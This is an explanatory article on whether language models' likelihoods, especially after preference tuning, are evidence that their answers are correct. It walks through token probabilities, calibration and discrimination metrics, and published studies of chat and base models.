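# Can a preference-tuned language model's own likelihoods serve as evidence that its answers are correct?

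## Likelihoods and preference tuning explained

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by choosing one piece after another according to these probabilities. Anyone with access to the probabilities can also calculate how probable the model makes an existing answer, which is called the answer's likelihood. Developers often treat it as a measure of the model's confidence and use it to rank candidate answers, flag likely errors or select training data.

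Most models that people use have also undergone preference tuning, which trains them on judgements of which of two answers is better. This tuning shifts the model's probabilities, and the judges may reward accuracy, a pleasant manner or a mixture of the two, so it is unclear how far a tuned model's likelihoods are still evidence that its answers are correct.

### From tokens to whole answers

A model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Suppose that someone asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and that the model gives the first token of the reply these invented probabilities: 0.40 for "Sydney", 0.35 for "Canberra" and 0.25 for "It's". After "It's", the next token is "Canberra" with probability 0.80 and "Sydney" with probability 0.20. Each word counts as one token here, and the reply always stops after the name of a city. (Real models often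 split words, and stopping is itself a token with its own probability.)

The likelihood of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the reply. "It's Canberra" has a likelihood of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. Products of many probabilities shrink towards zero and are awkward to compute with, so practitioners usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the reply's log-probability, which is never above zero and is closer to zero for more probable replies.

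| Reply | Likelihood | Log-probability | Log-probability per token | The average as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| Canberra | 0.35 | −1.05 | −1.05 | 0.35 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| It's Sydney | 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0.22 |

Each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than one, so longer answers tend to score lower regardless of their content. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token reply has a likelihood of 0.53 and a hundred-token reply about 0.00003. The usual remedy, length normalisation, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Both replies then get the same score, equivalent to a probability of 0.9 per token.

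Averaging also changes the ranking. In the table, "It's Canberra" moves from third to first because its second token was easy to predict after "It's". The averaged scores are no longer probabilities of anything; the four in the last column add up to about 1.4. In a long sentence, averaging also shrinks the effect of the one token that matters. If a model gives each of the five tokens in "The capital of Australia is" a probability of 0.95, then gives "Canberra" 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.20, the right sentence is four times as likely as the wrong one, but their averaged scores are 0.92 and 0.73.

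Whether averaging helps depends on the task. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, choose among listed answers by likelihood. Averaging per token raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0% on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

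### Four probabilities for one question

In the table, "Sydney" is the single most likely reply, but Canberra has the higher total probability, 0.55 to 0.45, when both wordings of each answer are counted. Averaging does not remove this discrepancy. Holtzman and colleagues call the cause surface form competition, in which different wordings of one answer share a fixed amount of probability. In their example, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America. It ranks "USA" above "Canada", but ranks "Canada" higher when the listed option is "U.S. of A."

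Splitting probability among wordings does not always affect the model's choice. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), it cannot have changed the choice if the total probability on unlisted wordings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. In the Australian example, the gap between "Sydney" and "Canberra" is 0.05 and the unlisted wordings hold 0.25, so the split could have changed the choice, and in this case it did.

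The *probability of an exact text*, such as 0.35 for "Canberra", is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a model favours an answer. Three other quantities avoid the problem of wording, and people often call each of them "the model's confidence".

One such likelihood is the *probability of an option letter*. The prompt lists the choices, say (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth, and the score for Canberra is the probability that the next token is "B". Because each option is scored by a single token, the score doesn't include the probability of the answer's wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the letter probabilities of Anthropic's large pretrained models were well calibrated, meaning that options given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial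 that the prompt showed the options before the model chose. But a letter's probability depends on the other options listed. Replacing Sydney with Hobart would probably raise the probability of Canberra, though the evidence for Canberra would not have changed. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", so that comparing the listed answers was no longer enough, accuracy and calibration got markedly worse.

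*P(True)* scores one answer at a time, without the list. In the version that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the prompt repeats the question, adds "Proposed Answer: Canberra", and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability of "(A)". It is a next-token probability that changes with the prompt, so it can't simply be treated as the model's real opinion, even though it is the only one of the four quantities whose prompt mentions correctness. Without worked examples in the prompt, Kadavath and colleagues got values near 50% for typical answers. On short-answer questions, the scores were considerably better when the prompt first showed several of the model's own sampled answers. Because each answer gets its own prompt, the values for competing answers can add up to more than 1. For example, P(True) could be 0.7 for Canberra and 0.6 for Sydney.

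P(True) even depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six tuned models the same answers, placed in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. P(True) was higher by 0.16 on average when the answer was in the model's turn, and by 0.31 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models from Google.

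*Semantic confidence* adds up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning. For Canberra that gives 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. No one can list every wording of a real answer, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimate it by sampling. They draw many replies to the same question, have another language model reduce each reply to a short answer, and take the share of the most common one. The estimate requires many runs of the model and is noisy when there are few. With a true share of 0.55, ten samples will commonly contain four to seven replies naming Canberra. Semantic confidence also measures only how consistently a model gives the same answer, so a model that wrongly names Sydney nine times out of ten has a semantic confidence of 0.9.

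So a model might give 0.35 for the text "Canberra", 0.85 for the letter B, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.55 for semantic confidence, all on the same question. These figures are compatible because they are probabilities of different events. A claim that a model's probabilities are trustworthy therefore means little unless it specifies which event they refer to.

### What each stage of training rewards

All four quantities come from next-token probabilities, and each stage of training changes those probabilities for a different purpose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the usual order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

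**Pretraining** adjusts the model to give more probability to whichever token actually came next in a very large body of text. Most of the training effort goes into this stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of the project's 56 days, and all later stages took the rest.

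Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text and isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3, a tuned descendant of the same model, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped. Both models gave the right name, and tuning mostly changed the rest of the text.

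**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to predict good example answers that developers have collected for a set of prompts. It uses the same mathematics as pretraining. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the training stages of the small open model OLMo 2, the only difference in the objective that affects likelihood is that it counts just the tokens of the reply. If the example answers are full sentences, the model learns to give more probability to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and less to "Canberra" alone, even if its knowledge of Australia has not changed.

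Preference tuning needs a different kind of data, the **preference pair**, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for which answer is better. Comparing answers is easier than writing them, so raters can judge answers they could not have written. But the label is relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer often is not correct in any absolute sense, and that both answers may be right or both wrong. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. A rater choosing between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, a planned city between Sydney and Melbourne" can only express a taste, since both are correct. If the choice is instead between "Sydney" and a longer, politer answer that also names Sydney, the rater will mark a false answer as the better one.

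Often no human chooses the preferred answer. In many open datasets, a strong language model rates the answers. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, the chosen answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. The larger model is surely right more often, but it is also more fluent and thorough, and the labels don't distinguish correctness from fluency or thoroughness.

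**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number for an answer, to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. Then the model being tuned generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. RLHF therefore rewards answers that raters are predicted to choose, and it rewards truth to the extent that raters recognised it and the reward model learned to score it higher.

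A reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, and a language model trained hard enough to maximize its scores will drift towards texts that score well without being good. To limit the drift, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, called the **reference model**, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from the copy's. The stronger the penalty, the less the reward can change the model.

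*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or new answers generated during training. For each pair, it widens the gap between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers, measuring both against the reference model. Only this gap is rewarded. Lambert notes that in practice both likelihoods often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, so training on a preferred answer can make that answer less probable than before.

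**RLVR**, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the rater with a program that checks the result. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the standard form, in which an answer scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. A checker that looks for "Canberra" would reward "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" equally and give "Sydney" nothing, however well it was phrased. Of the methods used after pretraining, RLVR is tied most directly to correctness. But it works only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, code or questions with a known short answer, and it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer.

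Training recipes do not always follow this order. Lambert describes leading models that go through many rounds of these stages, and a newer pattern in which developers train several specialist models and then train a single final model to match them. The developers of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, used nine specialists. Every stage affects the final probabilities, and we cannot tell from a probability alone which stage is responsible for it.

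Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "It's Canberra" a likelihood of 0.20, and the finished model gives it 0.90. Training may have taught the model to favour correct answers. Raters may instead have preferred a phrase to a bare name, or thousands of example answers may have begun with "It's", making that wording familiar and so easier to predict whether or not the answer is true. Approval and familiarity could have raised the likelihood of "It's Sydney" just as much, so we can't tell from the higher likelihood alone whether it reflects truth, approval or familiarity.

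## What would make a likelihood evidence of correctness

A score is evidence that an answer is correct if right answers get that score more often than wrong ones do. The Bayes factor measures how much more often:

$$\mathrm{BF}(s) = \frac{P(\text{score is } s \mid \text{answer is right})}{P(\text{score is } s \mid \text{answer is wrong})}$$

A factor of 1 means that the score carries no information about correctness. A factor above 1 is evidence that the answer is correct, and a factor below 1 is evidence that it is wrong. The definition does not depend on why the score is high. A likelihood that rose only because raters liked thorough answers would still be evidence of correctness if thorough answers were more often right.

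Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers a score of 0.99, and 80 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.90, and 40 of those are right. The high score therefore goes to 80 of the 120 right answers (0.67) and 20 of the 80 wrong ones (0.25), so its Bayes factor in favor of correctness is 0.67 / 0.25, or about 2.7. For the low score it is 0.33 / 0.75, or 0.44, so in this example a score of 0.90 is evidence against an answer, even though 0.90 is a high probability.

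By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer is right, given its score, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the score's Bayes factor. The odds beforehand are 120 to 80, or 1.5, and multiplying by 2.7 gives about 4 to 1, which is the 80% we started from. If the model is right on only 20% of a harder set of questions and the factor stays at 2.7, a high score raises the probability that an answer is right from 20% to about 40%. The score is equally strong evidence in both cases, but most of the high-scoring answers in the harder set are wrong.

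### Calibration and discrimination

The scores in the example are useful evidence and poor probabilities. Calibration requires that 99% of the answers scored 0.99 be right, and only 80% are. The usual measure of such errors, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

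$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

With two equal groups, that is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.345.

Discrimination is a score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and its usual measure is AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. The formula in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) counts a tie as half a win. In the example, the right answer scores higher with probability 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50, and the two tie with probability 0.42, so AUROC is 0.50 + 0.42/2 = 0.71.

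Replacing every score of 0.99 with 0.80 and every 0.90 with 0.40 reduces ECE to zero. AUROC stays at 0.71 because it depends only on the order of the scores, and the Bayes factor stays at 2.7 because the two groups still contain the same answers. A score can also be perfectly calibrated without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but cannot rank answers. In this example, that constant would be 0.60.

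The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into parts, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is larger when the groups' accuracies are further from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. For the original scores, the sum is 0.143 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.343. Relabelling reduces the first term to zero and doesn't change the other two.

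| Scores given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Bayes factor of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 1 |

The last two rows look equally good by ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for three confidence signals. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which were statistically indistinguishable. Yet the signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words.

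Relabelling is also common practice. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) fitted a curve that converts the average entropy of a tuned model's next-token probabilities (how widely they spread over the possible tokens) into a probability of being right. ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.021, but the AUROC of the entropy was only 0.599. The Brier score went from 0.285 to 0.247, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 that would result from giving every answer a score of 0.5.

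Another limit of calibration is that it checks scores only on average. Real probabilities must also be consistent with one another, so "Canberra" can't be more probable than "Canberra or Sydney". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration left such inconsistencies unchanged.

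For many systems, the practical use of a score is to decide when to answer. In selective answering, the system answers only when the score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.95, the example system has a coverage of 50%, and its error rate falls from 40% to 20%. It also withholds 40 of its 120 right answers.

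The share of correct answers that must be discarded rises quickly as the acceptable error rate falls. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The share discarded fell below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95, whereas published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Better calibration would not reduce this loss, but it would help with choosing the threshold. A calibrated system that answers only when its confidence is above 0.95 is wrong at most 5% of the time, so the threshold can be set without looking up the correct answers.

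### Fifteen chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) measured both properties in the same models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. The final version, published in a journal in 2025, covers 15 chat-tuned models: 13 open ones from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model answered 21,407 multiple-choice questions from five standard datasets, each under two phrasings of the prompt. The prompts asked for only the letter of the answer, and Plaut and colleagues used the probability of the letter the model chose as the score.

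Most of the models were heavily overconfident. They often gave probabilities above 0.95 to groups of answers when only 60% of the answers were right. The table shows seven of the 15 models. Its calibration error is the expected calibration error (ECE), computed with ten groups of equal size and averaged over datasets and phrasings.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
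| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.384 | 0.642 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.221 | 0.756 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.115 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 0.842 |

Falcon 7B has the smallest calibration error of all 15 models but the worst discrimination. It was close to guessing, and its scores were suitably low, but they hardly differed between correct and incorrect answers. Llama 3.0 70B's scores are far better evidence of correctness, even though its calibration error is nearly three times as large.

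To check that the discrimination was not due to chance, Plaut and colleagues ran 280 Mann–Whitney tests of whether right answers tend to rank above wrong ones, one for each combination of model, dataset, phrasing and type of score. The second type of score was the logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. OpenAI did not release logits for its two models. Because so many tests would produce some false positives, the study required a p-value below 0.0001. The scores met this threshold in 233 tests, and in 197 of the 200 that did not involve the weak Falcon and Llama 2 models.

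More accurate models also had better discrimination. Across the 15 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with AUROC and −0.07 with calibration error, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Plaut and colleagues conclude that we can expect discrimination, but not calibration, to improve as models become more capable. The pattern is clear, but it comes from 15 models, many from the same families, and has large exceptions such as Yi 34B. It also doesn't cover models trained to reason at length before answering, because OpenAI released no probabilities for the ones available at the time.

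They then let the models abstain. A right answer earned one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer lost two points. For each model, they chose the abstention threshold that worked best on just 20 questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per hundred questions, with abstentions on 46% of them. GPT-4o's score rose only slightly, from 59.9 to 61.4. Falcon 7B's rose from −111.8 to −5.7, mainly because it declined to answer. Any model with a negative score can raise it to zero by abstaining on every question.

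The multiple-choice format made the experiment clean but limits how far the results generalize. Every question had exactly one right option, and a single token identified the model's choice. On an open question, a low probability may mean that the model has no good answer or that the probability is split among several. Plaut and colleagues also tested only tuned models, because many base models would not answer in the required format, so the results don't show what effect tuning had.

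### Comparing answers to the same question

Each model in that experiment gave one answer per question, so AUROC measured how well the scores ranked answers to different questions. That is the right test for a system that must decide which questions to leave to a human. A system that samples several answers to one question and picks the most probable needs scores that rank correct answers to that question above incorrect ones. If a model gave every answer to an easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to a hard question 0.3, its scores could have an excellent AUROC across questions but would be useless for choosing among answers to any one of them.

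*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) defines within-question discrimination as how often a right response has higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question. This happened more often when the gap in confidence between the two responses was larger.

The likelihood of a whole response tracks correctness better across questions than among responses to the same prompt. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on six benchmarks. Across the questions of one benchmark, tuned models mostly gave higher log-probabilities to correct responses, most clearly on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Among 32 responses to each prompt, however, the correlations between likelihood and correctness were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. On a typical prompt from the other benchmarks,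 the more probable response was about as likely to be worse as better.

This is plausibly because much of the signal across questions comes from difficulty. Easy questions get responses that are both more probable and more often correct, and that association disappears among responses to the same question. Length may add to the signal, since hard problems tend to need longer solutions, which have lower likelihoods. Zenn and Geiping found that the correlation between likelihood and correctness within a prompt was more positive when more of the 32 responses were correct, though this varied widely. So likelihood helps most in choosing between responses when the model would probably have been right anyway.

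### Four premises

To go from "the model gives this answer a high probability" to "this answer is probably correct", without checking the answer, someone has to assume roughly the following:

1. The number concerns the answer and not its wording.
2. Pretraining tied the number to truth.
3. Preference tuning preserved the tie.
4. The case at hand resembles those on which someone checked the tie.

The probability of an option letter meets the requirement about wording by design, but the likelihood of a free-form reply does not. Plaut and colleagues repeated their analysis with the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response. Some models then looked underconfident, possibly because they had added an explanation whose tokens lowered the product. Accuracy and AUROC were still correlated, at 0.83, but the responses were still very short replies to multiple-choice questions.

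There is good evidence that pretraining makes probability track correctness for at least one of the quantities, semantic confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' semantic confidence was well calibrated on open-ended questions. But on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a required format, Zenn and Geiping found that base models tended to give lower probability to right responses than to wrong ones. A text that ignores the instruction may be the more ordinary continuation.

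Whether preference tuning preserves the link between likelihood and correctness depends on how it changes the scores of right answers and of wrong ones. If tuning raised every score in the worked example and kept their order, calibration would suffer but the Bayes factor would not change. Suppose instead that raters like confident, fluent answers, and that tuning moves 20 of the wrong answers from the low score to the high one. Half of the wrong answers then have the high score instead of a quarter, and the high score's Bayes factor falls from 2.7 to 1.3. Overconfidence alone is therefore weak grounds for dismissing a tuned model's likelihoods. They become weaker evidence when tuning raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Something like this may happen when a model judges its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found wrong answers whose P(True) was near zero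 in the user's turn but rose to as much as 0.6 in the model's own turn.

Anyone who has a sample of the tuned model's answers, with the right ones marked, can measure the Bayes factor directly, without relying on either assumption about training. It doesn't matter which stage produced it. The 20 labelled questions were used this way for selective answering. But the measurement applies to a new case only if that case resembles the sample, and even two multiple-choice tests can differ too much. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an AUROC of 0.84 on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, and 0.62 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

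It can also fail within one conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured a model's confidence when it first answered a question and again after the user tried to persuade it. The AUROC of the answer's likelihood fell from about 0.85 to 0.63, and its ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.41. After the user's message, the likelihood better predicted which answer the model would keep than which answer was true. A developer who checked only first answers would miss this.

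### The case for reporting calibration

Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because developers seldom publish the figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers gave results on dozens of benchmarks for all nine models but reported calibration for none. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration and the effect of RLHF on it.

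Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that leaving calibration out of evaluations is a matter of habit. Measuring it requires only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct, and most benchmarks in multiple choice, short answers, mathematics and code already supply both. Leaving it out harms users, who get no warning of a confident error. It also harms research, because researchers use models to grade other models, write training data and select examples, often trusting confidence scores that nobody has checked. They also think the omission makes calibration worse, since developers train for what they measure.

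Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result and major leaderboard to include a calibration score, and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method, much like missing training settings. These scores would show differences that accuracy does not. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), two Llama models chose the right option 95.7% and 95.0% of the time, but their expected calibration errors were 0.123 and 0.039. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept that for open-ended writing, where many answers are acceptable, researchers must first work out what confidence and correctness mean.

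The proposal is sensible, but part of the argument for it concerns discrimination rather than calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense motivate it with two models that are both right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors. Flagging errors requires discrimination, since a model that attached 0.9 to every answer would be perfectly calibrated and would flag nothing. They know that a constant score can bring ECE to zero, and they recommend no single measure, but they call AUROC less useful for deployment. That is true for a user who sees one score and has no labelled data to correct it. A developer with labelled data can fix poor calibration by remapping the scores, but no remapping that preserves their order can improve discrimination.

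The results of Plaut and colleagues show how much the choice of metric matters. Yi 34B is more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo and has about half its calibration error, so a leaderboard with only those two metrics would rank it higher. But GPT-3.5 Turbo has the higher AUROC, and it scores 27.9 to Yi 34B's 14.2 when models can abstain and lose two points for each error.

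## How pretraining ties probability to truth

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

The average loss is lowest when the probabilities are honest. If an answer turns out to be right with frequency $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the average loss, counting all other answers together, is

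$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and this has its minimum at $p = q$. Take a model that is 70% confident on a large group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.696, which would fall to 0.673 if it gave those answers 60% instead. The correction is simple because the model doesn't have to find out which answers are wrong. It only has to lower its confidence wherever it was 70% confident.

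A loss that rewards honest probabilities in this way is called a proper loss. Accuracy doesn't have this property, because if the same model earned one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it would do best by giving its most likely answer 100%. Any probability left on the alternatives would lower its expected score.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) generalise the example in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* For a strictly proper loss (one that only the true probabilities minimise), a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when remapping its scores cannot lower its loss. Even a constant score can meet this requirement, so the argument from proper losses gives a reason to expect calibration after pretraining, but not good discrimination.

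### From tokens to meanings

The argument applies directly to an option letter, which is a single token. It is less obvious why it should apply to semantic confidence, because the pretraining loss scores "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as unrelated texts. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation in several steps but prove only some of them.

Semantic confidence depends on a function that sorts every possible reply into a class, such as "names Canberra" or "names Sydney". It is the total probability the model gives to replies in the most likely class, and the model counts as right if that class contains the reference answer. The mathematics works for any way of sorting replies, but the case of interest is sorting by meaning.

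Nakkiran and colleagues next describe a correction for an overconfident model. It multiplies the probability of every reply in the leading class by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Lowering a class from 0.70 to 0.60 takes a factor of 0.643: the class shrinks to 0.45, the other replies still total 0.30, and 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. The factor may depend on the model's confidence but not on whether the answer is right. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss on them, a condition they call local loss optimality. The proof covers every model and every way of sorting replies into classes, and a more general version covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

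The theorem doesn't establish that any real model meets the condition, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that if a model could easily have learned a correction that lowers its loss, pretraining would have taught it that correction. They prove a similar result for simpler networks, where training a slightly larger network captures whatever a small one could have corrected. For language models it remains an assumption, though a fairly modest one, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible.

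Because the model writes one token at a time, some corrections are harder to make than others. Suppose a correction halves the weight of every reply naming Canberra in the Australian example. After rescaling, the probability of "Canberra" as the first token falls from 0.35 to 0.24. The probability of "It's" must also fall, from 0.25 to 0.21, because most replies that begin with it go on to name Canberra. To make this change, the model needs some estimate of where each opening leads before it has written anything.

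Nakkiran and colleagues prove that such estimates would be enough. A small fixed calculation converts the original token probabilities into the corrected ones, given the chance of ending up in the leading class both at the start and after each possible next token. This shows that the correction has a simple form, but not that training would find it.

They conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. A model could meet this condition without knowing the right answer. For example, it could predict that, when asked for Australia's capital, it will name Canberra 55% of the time and Sydney 45%. Researchers can therefore check the condition without an answer key.

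### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture in more than 650 evaluations, using Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions that its makers chose to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). Each prompt included five worked examples, which led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after writing out its working (chain-of-thought reasoning). The model answered each question 50 times. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

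The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, and nearly all of them were. Calibration was similar whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, by contrast, found that the probabilities of option letters were better calibrated in larger models.

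The theory gives no reason to expect tuned models to be calibrated, because RLHF, DPO and RLVR don't train with a proper loss, though calibration might survive them. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained with cross-entropy, did better. The two fine-tuned versions differ only in the DPO stage, which suggests that DPO caused the miscalibration, but the comparison covers only models derived from one base model.

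Chain-of-thought reasoning should also break the mechanism, since a model working through a hard problem usually can't predict its final answer in advance. On both mathematics datasets, base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, but poorly calibrated and underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many replies disagreed with it. For example, 30 of 50 replies might reach the right number while the rest scattered, giving a confidence of 0.6 that understates how likely the answer is to be correct. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

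To test the condition itself, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the full model's eventual answers straight from the question. They did this on GSM8K for all three styles of reply, which gave 15 cases. Where the add-on predicted the model's answers poorly, the model was also poorly calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the other results do. However, the poorly predicted cases were the ones with chain-of-thought reasoning, plus the smallest model answering in sentences, so the pattern comes largely from the difference between chain-of-thought and the other styles within one family of models.

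The theory also explains why image classifiers are often severely overconfident, even though their developers commonly train them with a proper loss too. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models monitor the loss on new text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise.

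The results for base models cover only the semantic confidence of the leading answer. They don't guarantee that a runner-up with a probability of 0.2 is right 20% of the time, or that the likelihood of one exact reply is calibrated.

### Likely falsehoods

Minimizing cross-entropy pushes a model's probabilities to match its training text, so they track truth only to the extent that the text is true. If 70% of the passages that answer some question repeat a misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.70, which accurately reflects the text even though the answer is false. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, because its questions are unrepresentative of the text that models learn from.

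Calibration is an average, so measuring it on an ordinary set of questions can hide such cases. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions. It gets all ten questions about popular misconceptions wrong and 70 of the other 90 right. The model is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, even though it was 70% confident in ten false answers about misconceptions. The theory also applies to subsets of questions that the model can easily recognise. But recognising misconceptions wouldn't help here, because shifting the answer towards the truth would raise the loss on text that repeats the misconception.

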